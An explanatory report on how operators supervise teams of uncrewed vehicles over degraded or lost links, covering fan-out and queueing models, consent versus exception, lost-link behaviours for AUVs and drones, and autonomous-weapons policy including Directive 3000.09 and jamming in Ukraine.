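Neglect time is how long a vehicle works acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it to bring it back to acceptable performance. A vehicle that alternates between the two has a cycle as long as their sum, and it occupies the operator only for the interaction time. Fan-out, an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can supervise, is the number of interactions that fit into one cycle:

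fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a vehicle works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the cycle lasts 12 minutes and the fan-out is six. With six vehicles, the operator never gets a break, and each vehicle must need help just as the operator finishes with the previous one.

Real vehicles don't take turns so neatly. Two may need help at once, in which case one has to wait in a queue. A vehicle may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

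fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Three minutes of waiting cut the estimate from six vehicles to three.

Cummings and Mitchell count waiting as if it occupied the operator, because they treat it as time when the operator should have been helping. They intend their result as an upper limit rather than a forecast. If waiting only made each vehicle's cycle longer, the operator would have time for (10 + 3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 7.5 vehicles, but this higher number is undesirable because it depends on vehicles standing idle and needing less attention.

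### How long vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation of four highly automated aircraft attacking air defences. Twelve people took part, nine of them with some pilot training. Each completed a 30-minute session with seven events that required a new plan and another with 13. They used one of four displays, so only three people tried each:

| Display | What the software did |
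|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and arrival times in a text table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as coloured timelines |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

Vehicles waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. For example, participants left an aircraft circling after forgetting to fire at its target. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Total waiting also includes the time vehicles waited while the operator worked on their problem, which the fan-out formula counts as interaction.

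In the harder session, the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The 36 percent reduction came with the superactive display, so operators still lost track of aircraft when the software did most of the routine work. The groups were too small to compare the displays precisely. The software counted a problem as missed when a vehicle needed help and the operator wasn't doing anything, so it could have counted operators who were thinking about the problem.

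On a poor link, even a perfectly attentive operator can't notice a problem until the vehicle reports it. These aircraft reported continuously, so the measured waits are probably a lower limit for vehicles that don't.

### Waiting grows with the team

The fan-out formula takes the waiting time as a fixed number, but the queue depends on how many vehicles there are. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for one repairer who looks after several machines, which fits a supervisor quite well. It assumes that vehicles need help at random, that the help takes a random length of time, and that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time. For N vehicles, the share of time when nobody needs the operator is:

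idle share = 1 ÷ sum of [N! ÷ (N − k)! × (interaction time ÷ neglect time)ᵏ], for k from 0 to N

The average wait in the queue follows from it:

average wait = N × interaction time ÷ (1 − idle share) − neglect time − interaction time

With an average neglect time of 10 minutes and an average interaction time of 2, the model gives these results:

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait | Time each vehicle works acceptably |
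|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 20 s | 81% |
| 3 | 47% | 45 s | 78% |
| 4 | 60% | 1 min 18 s | 75% |
| 5 | 72% | 1 min 59 s | 72% |
| 6 | 81% | 2 min 51 s | 67% |
| 8 | 93% | 5 min 12 s | 58% |

With six vehicles, the wait is almost exactly the three minutes in the earlier example. But if the company cuts the team to three vehicles, the number given by the formula, the wait falls to 45 seconds and the operator has time to spare. With four vehicles, the formula's estimate matches the team size, since 10 ÷ (2 + 1.3) + 1 is almost exactly 4.

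Four is also the largest team in the table that keeps the operator below 70 percent busy. Several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found significantly worse performance above that level. However, the queueing model includes only vehicles waiting their turn, so four may be too many if the operator also overlooks problems.

### When all the vehicles call at once

Both formulas assume that the vehicles are alike, work independently and can reach the operator whenever they need help. The last assumption fails when vehicles can communicate only during contact windows.

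The harbour AUV works alone for 50 minutes and then spends ten at the buoy. If the operator needs all ten minutes, the fan-out is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. This holds if six AUVs make contact one after another through the hour. But if all six follow the same timetable, they are all in contact during the same ten minutes. The operator has time for only one, the other five leave with their old orders, and the operator then has no vehicle to attend to for the next 50 minutes.

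When vehicles share a window, a separate limit applies:

vehicles per window = length of window ÷ interaction time

An operator who spends two minutes on each vehicle can attend to five in a ten-minute window. If each interaction also needs three exchanges with an AUV 15 kilometres away, the 22-second round trips add over a minute, and the operator has time for only three vehicles. The operator could save time by reading one AUV's report while waiting for another's reply, if the modem can handle both exchanges without the messages colliding.

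Staggered contacts avoid the crowding, but six of them fill the hour, so an AUV that arrives five minutes late takes time from the next one. Keeping the operator below 70 percent busy leaves 42 minutes an hour for contacts, enough for four full ones. The crew also has to plan each survey route so that its vehicle reaches the buoy on time, which may use up some of the time the extra vehicles were supposed to save.

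If a vehicle can work alone for only 10 minutes (its neglect time) but has no contact for 50, it will do nothing useful for 40. Putting that wait into the formula gives a fan-out of 1.2, even if the operator was free the whole time. Better orders, better software or more frequent contact would help, but a second operator wouldn't.

### Predicting performance instead of a limit

A company that is choosing between six vehicles and eight needs to know how much more work eight would do, and how many it might lose. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, tried to predict this from recordings of people at work. Their model repeats four steps until the simulated mission ends:

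1. It picks a recorded length of time that an operator took to choose the next vehicle.
2. It picks which vehicle the operator chose, using recordings from similar situations.
3. It picks a recorded sequence of what happened to such a vehicle while the operator was helping it.
4. It picks a recorded sequence of what such a vehicle did afterwards, when nobody was attending to it.

Meanwhile, the other vehicles continue their own sequences. The researchers ran the simulation 5,000 times and averaged the results. Unlike the queueing model, the simulation can represent an operator who pays too much attention to one vehicle or hurries as the deadline approaches.

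In an experiment to test this, 64 people directed two, four, six and eight simulated robots in a building that would blow up after eight minutes. Each robot had to reach an object, pick it up and carry it out. The operator helped with the pick-up by finding an American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera picture. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

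Sixteen people worked without aids, and the others had one or both of two aids. One was a simulated vision system that suggested two possible cities and was right 70 to 75 percent of the time. The other, management by exception, let idle robots choose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds.

Larger teams collected more objects, up to six robots. Teams of eight did not collect significantly more than teams of six, and both sizes lost more robots than teams of four. The table above shows a similar pattern. Doubling the team from four to eight raises the number of vehicles working at any moment only from about 3.0 to 4.6, because vehicles in the larger team spend much longer waiting.

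Crandall and colleagues built their model from the group without aids and then changed the recordings to represent each aid. For the vision system, they shortened the time spent finding a city, using times from a separate trial that showed an average saving of about five seconds. For management by exception, they replaced long idle periods with sequences in which a robot set off by itself. The model predicted these improvements in score:

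| Aid | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system | 15% | 21% | 16% | 26% |
| Management by exception | 4% | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| Both | 16% | 33% | 41% | 59% |
| Both, with each lost robot costing twice as much | 9% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

The researchers made 24 predictions of objects collected and robots lost, and they name two that fell outside the 95 percent confidence intervals of the real results. This is limited support for the model, because the intervals came from groups of 16 and were fairly wide, and the researchers had scaled the predictions to remove the model's errors for the group without aids. With both aids, the model predicted more objects collected and fewer robots lost than the participants achieved for every team size. In the experiment, only the two aids together produced a statistically significant increase in objects collected.

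The model predicted that management by exception would reduce losses in small teams, but losses rose, although not significantly. Crandall and colleagues suggest that the participants may have trusted the automation too much. The model was based on recordings of people working without that automation, so it couldn't account for such a change in behaviour. A company that used recordings from a good link to plan for a bad one would have the same problem, because operators probably behave differently when they can't see or reach their vehicles.

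### Consent or exception with several aircraft

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft using manual control, management by consent or management by exception. They also varied how reliable the automation's advice was. People performed clearly better with management by consent than with either alternative, even though management by exception would seem to let an operator supervise more vehicles because each one needs fewer responses.

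The results for workload and awareness are harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues report in their summary that workload rose with the number of aircraft under manual control and consent, but stayed roughly constant under exception. Under all three arrangements, awareness fell as aircraft were added, and it was lowest under consent. But they also call consent the highest level of automation, which is wrong by their own definitions, because a system that waits for permission has less authority than one that acts without it. Ruff's group ranks exception as the more autonomous of the two.

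Ho and colleagues may have misworded one phrase, or they may have swapped the results for consent and exception. If they swapped them, awareness was lowest under exception, which would fit the common finding that people lose track of automation that rarely requires their input. The performance result doesn't depend on their summary, but their workload and awareness results are not a safe basis for choosing between consent and exception.

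Ho and colleagues report that when the automation was imperfect, people trusted it more as the number of aircraft rose under manual control, but less as the number rose at higher levels of automation.

Consent may lose its advantage when the link is poor. Ruff's participants could answer a proposal as soon as they read it. Four AUVs that share a contact window would each send a list of proposals, and any proposals the operator didn't get to would wait another hour. It is probably better to require consent only for the few actions that could do serious harm and to manage the rest by exception.

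### Delays between the vehicles

Vehicles in a team may also need to communicate with one another. Daniel Southern examined this in his MIT thesis, *Human-guided management of collaborating unmanned vehicles in degraded communication environments*. In his simulation, four vehicles had ten minutes to find and track ten targets in an area and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, and the operator approved the list of tasks and identified the targets.

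He compared three networks. In the first, the four vehicles and the ground station could all talk directly to each other. The second split the vehicles into two groups that communicated through the ground station. The sparsest connected the vehicles and the station in a one-way loop, in which each could send only to the next. Each link had a delay of between 0 and 10 seconds, and the delays added up as a message travelled around the loop. At the longest delay, a message could take 40 seconds to reach its destination, and a question and its answer took 50 seconds in total.

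Southern ran 3,780 simulations with a modelled operator. The model took an average of 6.8 seconds to identify a target and 5.2 seconds to review a plan, and it tried to change the plan 32 percent of the time. The delays affected some tasks much more than others:

| Task | Effect of delay |
|---|---|
| Area covered | Fell by 2 to 4 percentage points with any delay, then levelled off |
| Targets found | Fell by 2 to 4 points, then levelled off |
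| Time targets were tracked | Fell by about 4 points on the two better networks and 15 on the loop |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Fell by 15 points or more overall, and fastest on the loop |

Vehicles that can't exchange plans quickly may search some of the same ground, which probably explains the small loss in coverage. Tracking a moving target takes several messages, because the ground station has to announce the task and the vehicles have to agree on which of them will do it, all while the target keeps moving. Destroying a target requires the same steps and further approvals, each of which adds to the delay.

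Splitting the vehicles into groups removed eight of the 20 one-way connections but made almost no difference, because every vehicle could still reach the ground station directly. This suggests that, for a team of AUVs, one reliable connection from each vehicle to a coordinator may help more than many connections between vehicles. Southern recommends testing which connections matter most, since he tried only three arrangements.

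To test whether replanning more often could make up for the delays, Southern prompted the model to replan at intervals from 30 to 120 seconds. Frequent replanning improved tracking by about 3 points but reduced the area covered by about 6, because the vehicles spent less time searching. The effect didn't depend significantly on the delay or the network, so there was no sign that more replanning compensated for a worse link.

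The model operator is the simulation's main weakness. Southern could compare it with real participants only on a perfect link, so he had no data on how people behave when messages are late. Real operators might learn to plan further ahead, or might lose patience and send conflicting orders. The links also stayed open throughout, so the simulation covers delay and missing connections but not the long periods without contact that AUV crews face.

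### When a late order works better

Fan-out is calculated on the assumption that vehicles do worse the longer the operator leaves them alone. That isn't always true of a swarm, a large group of vehicles that follow simple rules and react mostly to their neighbours. After an order or a disturbance, a swarm needs time to settle, and a new order before then can split it. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when a swarm performs better because the operator waited before intervening.

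Suppose ten small AUVs are in two groups of five, 1,000 metres apart. The groups are travelling towards each other at one metre per second to meet halfway. They can exchange messages when they are within 200 metres of each other, and the operator's ship can contact only the western group. The operator now wants all ten at a site 600 metres north of the meeting point.

If the operator sends the order immediately, the western group reaches the site after 13 minutes. The eastern group never comes close enough to receive the order, so it waits at the old meeting point. The western group has to go back until it is within range, pass on the order and return. All ten vehicles are at the site after about 30 minutes.

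If the operator waits 6 minutes and 40 seconds, the groups are 200 metres apart when the order arrives. The western group passes it on at once, and all ten reach the site about 17 minutes after the operator first wanted to send the order. Waiting saves nearly 13 minutes. Waiting any longer would delay the team, so the operator needs to know when the groups will be in range.

The right moment to send an order is difficult to judge from old reports. An order with a precondition is safer, such as "go to the site once all ten vehicles are in contact". The operator can send it immediately, and the vehicles can detect when the condition is met. Waiting is a bad idea when an order would prevent a collision, because an order that reaches only half the swarm can still save that half.

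### Software that orders the supervisor's work

When several vehicles need help, the operator has to decide which to help first. A task manager is software that keeps a list of the waiting tasks and suggests an order. If delay costs a steady amount per minute and nothing has a deadline, a simple scheduling rule gives the lowest total cost:

priority = cost of each minute's delay ÷ minutes needed to help

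Suppose three AUVs are in contact for the next ten minutes. The cost is the number of vehicles that lose working time:

| Problem | Vehicles losing time | Minutes to help | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relay has stopped, and five other vehicles are waiting for it | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| An AUV is waiting for approval | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| An AUV is surveying with a badly set sonar | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

In this order, the operator finishes the tasks after 3, 4 and 10 minutes, and the vehicles lose a total of 6 × 3 + 4 + 10 = 32 minutes of work. In the opposite order, they lose 73 minutes.

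Contact windows can change which vehicle the operator should help first. If the AUV with the sonar problem will leave after six minutes and be away for 50, the usual order leaves no time to help it before it goes. It will lose 62 minutes before the operator corrects the setting, raising the total loss to 84 minutes. Helping it first reduces the total to 73. A task manager for a poor link therefore needs each vehicle's contact times as well as its problems.

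The experiment with four aircraft shows how such advice can distract operators. Cummings and Mitchell's active display looked for periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and recommended moving one of their deadlines. Each recommendation resolved one conflict but sometimes created another. Improving the schedule became an extra task, although the advice was meant to reduce the workload, and operators became so fixated on it that they stopped noticing what the aircraft needed now. In the harder session, their aircraft waited significantly longer than the superactive group's, both in the queue and with unnoticed problems.

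Prompts can cause similar problems. In the human experiment behind Southern's operator model, participants also received instructions to reclassify targets. They followed these instructions less accurately when the software prompted them to review the plan every 30 seconds than when it prompted them every 45 or 120 seconds. Southern set his model to respond correctly 40 percent of the time at the shortest interval and 70 percent at the longer ones.

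JPL's team used Copilot at the Subterranean Challenge final, which is good evidence that a supervisor can work with such an assistant under pressure. But the team used it in every mission, so there is no comparison with the same supervisor working alone, and no way to tell how much the assistant, the operator and the robots each contributed to the score.

The operators in the four-aircraft experiment could ignore the recommendations, but they still became absorbed in them. On a poor link, a task manager might distract the operator less if it did much of its work while the vehicles were out of contact, although Cummings and Mitchell didn't test this. Before six AUVs make contact, it could check their predicted battery charge and progress, draft the orders the operator is most likely to need, and sort the vehicles by when they will leave. When the reports arrive, the operator could begin with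 those that differ from the prediction.

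## What a vehicle may do when the link is gone

A task manager can only sort the calls that reach the operator. A vehicle that gets no answer has to follow the rules it left with, and those rules must cover how to interpret the lack of an answer.

### What silence permits

Suppose an AUV proposes a detour over an interesting object and receives no reply. It stays on its line under management by consent, which requires the operator's approval, but makes the detour under management by exception, which lets it act unless it receives an objection. In both cases, the AUV can't determine whether the operator agrees, is busy with another vehicle, never received the proposal or sent an answer that got lost.

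Which arrangement is better depends on which mistake costs more. Let q be the chance that the operator would object, H the harm of an unwanted action, D the cost of missing a wanted one, and L the chance that no answer gets through:

expected loss under consent = L × (1 − q) × D

expected loss under exception = L × q × H

L appears in both formulas, so a worse link increases both losses but doesn't change which is smaller. The table compares the detour with an action the AUV can't undo, cutting a scientific instrument loose from its mooring so that it floats up. It measures losses in ship time and assumes that half of all answers get lost:

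| | Detour | Cutting the mooring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the operator would object | 10% | 10% |
| Harm if unwanted | 20 min | 200 h |
| Cost of missing a wanted action | 60 min | 5 h |
| Expected loss under consent | 27 min | 2 h 15 min |
| Expected loss under exception | 1 min | 10 h |

Delayed messages widen the difference between taking the detour and cutting the mooring. A late veto can still shorten the detour, but it can't repair a mooring that has already been cut. If the AUV waits for approval before cutting, a late approval is still useful because the vehicle can return and cut the mooring the next day.

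Irreversible actions should usually need an operator's consent, unless waiting for it could also cause irreversible harm. For example, a leaking AUV may sink if it has to wait for permission to drop its emergency weight and float up.

Management by exception also needs a veto period longer than a message's round trip. In the experiments with simulated robots and aircraft, operators had 15 or 30 seconds to object. An AUV 15 kilometres away would have to wait 22 seconds for a veto even if the operator objected instantly. It would be safer still for the AUV to treat silence as permission only after receiving confirmation that its proposal had arrived.

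### Six lost-link behaviours

Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle is programmed to do when contact ends unexpectedly. It needs a trigger and a timer. For an aircraft with a continuous link, the trigger can be a few seconds of silence. An AUV is silent for most of its dive, so a missed scheduled contact is a better trigger.

Official rules for uncrewed aircraft emphasise predictability. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to other people. In American airspace, an uncrewed aircraft with a transponder can signal a lost link by transmitting the code 7400. Air traffic controllers can then keep other aircraft away, but they also need to know where the uncrewed aircraft will go.

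The timers below are examples. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres before a five-second timer expires and 1.2 kilometres before a one-minute timer does, but a very short timer will expire during every brief dropout.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Timer | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | A drone's control signal stops | 5 seconds | The drone hovers until it no longer has the charge to get home |
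| Retrace the route | A tunnel robot loses radio contact | 30 seconds | It meets another robot coming the other way in a narrow passage |
| Surface or land | An AUV misses two scheduled contacts | End of the second contact | It comes up in front of a ship |
| Return | Waiting hasn't restored a drone's link | 1 minute | The direct way home crosses a hill, or a headwind drains the battery |
| Continue | An AUV misses one contact | End of the contact | It enters an area that the port has closed since launch |
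| Continue with reduced authority | The operator's information passes an age limit | 70 minutes | The AUV may no longer leave its line and runs into a fishing net beside it |

A vehicle can use several of these in sequence. Suppose the modem on the harbour buoy breaks at 10:30. The AUV arrives at 10:50, receives no signal and can't tell whether the fault is in the buoy or in its own modem. It has orders to continue without detours after one missed contact and to surface beside the buoy after two. It surveys lines 7 and 8, returns at 11:50, again receives no signal and surfaces at noon.

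If the AUV had surfaced at 11:00, the crew would have had to relaunch it to get those two lines. If it had continued to the end of the survey, the operator might have heard nothing until the afternoon. The chosen order also helps the crew decide when to search. The AUV can surface without the acoustic link, so if it fails to appear at noon, it probably has a worse problem than a broken modem. Before noon, its silence is weak evidence of a serious fault.

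A link can also fail in only one direction. If the AUV still receives the ship's messages but the ship doesn't receive the AUV's, the vehicle appears lost to the operator, yet the AUV's timer never starts. The ship's messages should therefore include the number of the last report the ship received. If that number stops rising, the AUV can detect that its reports aren't getting through.

### Why the safe default depends on the place

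In open water, surfacing is usually a good default. Many AUVs carry a weight that they can drop to float up, and at the surface they can use radio and satellite navigation. Under an ice shelf, dropping the weight would pin the AUV against the ice, where neither its crew nor radio signals could reach it.

Returning to open water is safer, but only if the AUV turns back in time:

lowest safe charge = reserve + (distance to open water ÷ speed) × charge used per hour

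The harbour order's fixed limit of 20 percent charge would strand a vehicle that is 20 kilometres under the ice. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle needs 3.7 hours to get out. If it uses 11 percent of its charge an hour, as the harbour AUV normally does, it must turn back with at least 61 percent left to keep a 20 percent reserve. If it uses 16 percent an hour against a current, it needs 79 percent.

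British researchers lost their AUV Autosub2 under Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf in 2005. NUI, the vehicle that found the sunken car, was built to work under ice, and its designers planned for it to return on its own if its optical fibre broke.

The safest response to a lost link also depends on nearby traffic. An AUV beside a ferry berth may be safer on the bottom than at the surface, and a drone over a motorway should not land where it lost contact. The operator can divide the map into zones with different defaults, but the vehicle must locate itself accurately enough to select the right one. If an AUV's position estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance travelled, the error after 10 kilometres is 100 metres, as wide as the harbour order's margin around the ferry berth. An AUV that normally corrects its position at the buoy would lose that correction along with the link, so the margin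 should grow until the next correction.

### Limits on authority

An operator can limit authority by place, time, type of action and the age of the operator's last information. For the harbour AUV, the limits might be:

| Action | Place | Time | Age of the operator's last information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | Outside forbidden zones | Any | Any |
| Make a closer pass over an object | Survey area | Before 13:30 | Up to 70 minutes |
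| Cross the ferry route | Marked crossing | Between scheduled ferries | Up to 10 minutes |
| Cut a mooring line | Named mooring | During a contact | Current, with approval |

The AUV can calculate this age if each reply from the operator includes the number of the newest report the operator has received. At 10:30, when the operator's newest information is 32 minutes old, the AUV may still make a closer pass but may not cross the ferry route. The 70-minute limit lasts through the next scheduled contact, so the AUV keeps its authority during the normal silence between contacts but loses some of it soon after a missed contact.

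The age limit on each permission should reflect how quickly the facts behind it can change, so the limit for crossing the ferry route is much shorter than the other. Like the expiry time on an order, an age limit also stops an old approval from remaining valid indefinitely. The disadvantage is that the vehicle has the fewest choices when it has been out of contact longest, so it must always be allowed to take the actions needed to protect itself and other people.

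If a drone lands whenever it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can bring it down and collect it. If losing the link instead gives the vehicle more authority, jamming can trigger behaviour that the operator would have forbidden. It is safer for the vehicle to keep only the permissions it was granted before contact ended, so that losing the link never adds any.

### Directive 3000.09 on lost communications

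The use of force is the hardest case because it can kill people, nobody can undo it, and the enemy has a reason to cut the link. The main American policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

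The 2023 text has no rule specifically for degraded or lost communications. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

The current definitions preserve part of that rule. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact counts as autonomous. Unless it is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The old sentence directly restricted what a semi-autonomous weapon could do, while the review lets officials approve a weapon with wider authority.

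The nearest current rule requires testing and other measures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Without a link it can't obtain that input, so it must stop. But a weapon that loses contact while still within all its limits may continue, which makes the commander's choice of limits especially important.

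The directive also covers weapons managed by exception, which it calls operator-supervised. Their design must let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which operators cannot do if the link is lost. Some of these weapons are exempt from the senior review when they defend bases or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. The exemption includes weapons located away from the base they protect, whose operators may need a network to stop them.

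Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons still recognises many of their weaknesses, and lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes of failure. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the Department adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

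CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article, treated the revision as still to come. No revised version appears to have become public by early October 2026.

Other American guidance has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Currently, people initiate them. The change would move supervision from consent towards exception, and people would need a link to monitor the actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

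### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Russian jamming often cuts satellite navigation, video and command links to Ukrainian drones. Many Ukrainian drones now have a function called target lock. A person finds and marks a target in the drone's video, and software then follows it in the camera image. If the link fails, the software steers the last part of the flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes the same division of work, with people flying the drones manually until the final approach.

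According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the function is useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Jamming can cause this, but so can a steep dive in one type of drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal.

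Target lock is a tightly limited form of "continue". The drone has authority over one target for the last seconds of its flight, so it carries out the person's decision soon after they make it. Its authority is much wider if it has to find the target after contact ends.

*Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, also describes this wider use. One expert UNN interviewed expects that operators will still be needed, but says they can guide a drone to the target area and let it search for and identify the target there if contact is lost. He warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Another analyst, Oleksii Hetman, explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator would. Valle adds that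 full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

Zhluktenko says all systems now in use keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. Accounts of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, show that this description can cover very different degrees of human control. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays Ukraine's account, in which some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Both accounts can be true if people chose the group and software picked out the individual aircraft.

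Russia may have gone further with its V2U attack drone. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U can find, choose and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. The Ukrainian accounts, including this one, come largely from officials, soldiers and other experts on one side of the war, and they give no measured rates of wrong targets. They are good evidence that jamming has encouraged onboard guidance, but weak evidence of how reliably it works.

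### Whether a lost link justifies more autonomy

An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because American forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If a weapon needs a person's approval at the last moment, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. The article also points out that people don't continuously oversee existing conventional weapons. A commander uses judgement when authorising force, before launch. Directive 3000.09 bans no type of autonomous weapon.

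Opponents can reply that an earlier judgement holds only while the facts behind it remain true. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

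A tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The drones might find other vehicles there, or crews who have since surrendered. A person watching live video might notice and stop the attack.

Supporters of autonomy can answer that the commander should set a smaller area and a short time limit, and that the drones should abort if they don't find the formation. They can also argue that a person with a jammed, broken picture lacks current knowledge too. But time and area limits don't enable software to recognise a surrender. The chance that a person would object, q in the earlier formula, also grows as the information ages. It may be very small five seconds after a person marks a target, but it may not be after an hour's search.

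American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The case for autonomy is stronger when a drone is finishing an attack on a target that a person has just marked, because the person has already made the decision. It is weaker when the drone is searching for people or vehicles among civilians, because an old description of the target then replaces that decision, and the description is no more accurate when the link is jammed.

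The restriction can also be a choice rather than a technical limit. Just Security reports that Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to complete a whole mission under an operator's supervision. In 2023, however, the company's chief executive said the operator still had to approve each attack. Under that rule, losing the link stops the attack, whereas the same drone could continue if the operator had only a veto.

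### Responsibility for an earlier decision

Official policies leave responsibility with people. Under Directive 3000.09, anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites similar wording from other militaries, including British policy on "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle of "clear human responsibility".

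Those principles are harder to apply when several people made decisions hours apart. If the scattered tanks led the swarm to attack unlawfully, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether or how the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

The harbour survey offers a simpler case. One operator writes the order at 07:30, another takes over at noon, and at 13:10 the AUV damages a mooring while out of contact. The second operator couldn't have stopped it, so blaming whoever was on duty would be unfair. The cause is a better guide:

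| What went wrong | Whose decision to examine first |
|---|---|
| The mooring was on the chart, but the order left it out | The person who wrote or approved the order |
| The AUV broke a limit in its order | The people who built, tested and maintained it |
| A warning arrived during the noon contact, and nobody acted on it | The operator on duty |
| Everyone knew the AUV couldn't detect moorings | The manager who accepted the risk |

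More than one row can apply, so the crew needs a record of each version of the order, who approved it, what information the approver had and how old that information was. The crew also needs the AUV's log of the instruction it followed. At the noon handover, the second operator should review the permissions in force and, while the AUV is in contact, withdraw any that no longer make sense.

A similar record would show which picture the tank commander saw, when reconnaissance took it and what limits the commander set. Investigators could then ask whether the commander should have expected the formation to scatter within 20 minutes, and whether the order specified what the drones should do if it scattered.
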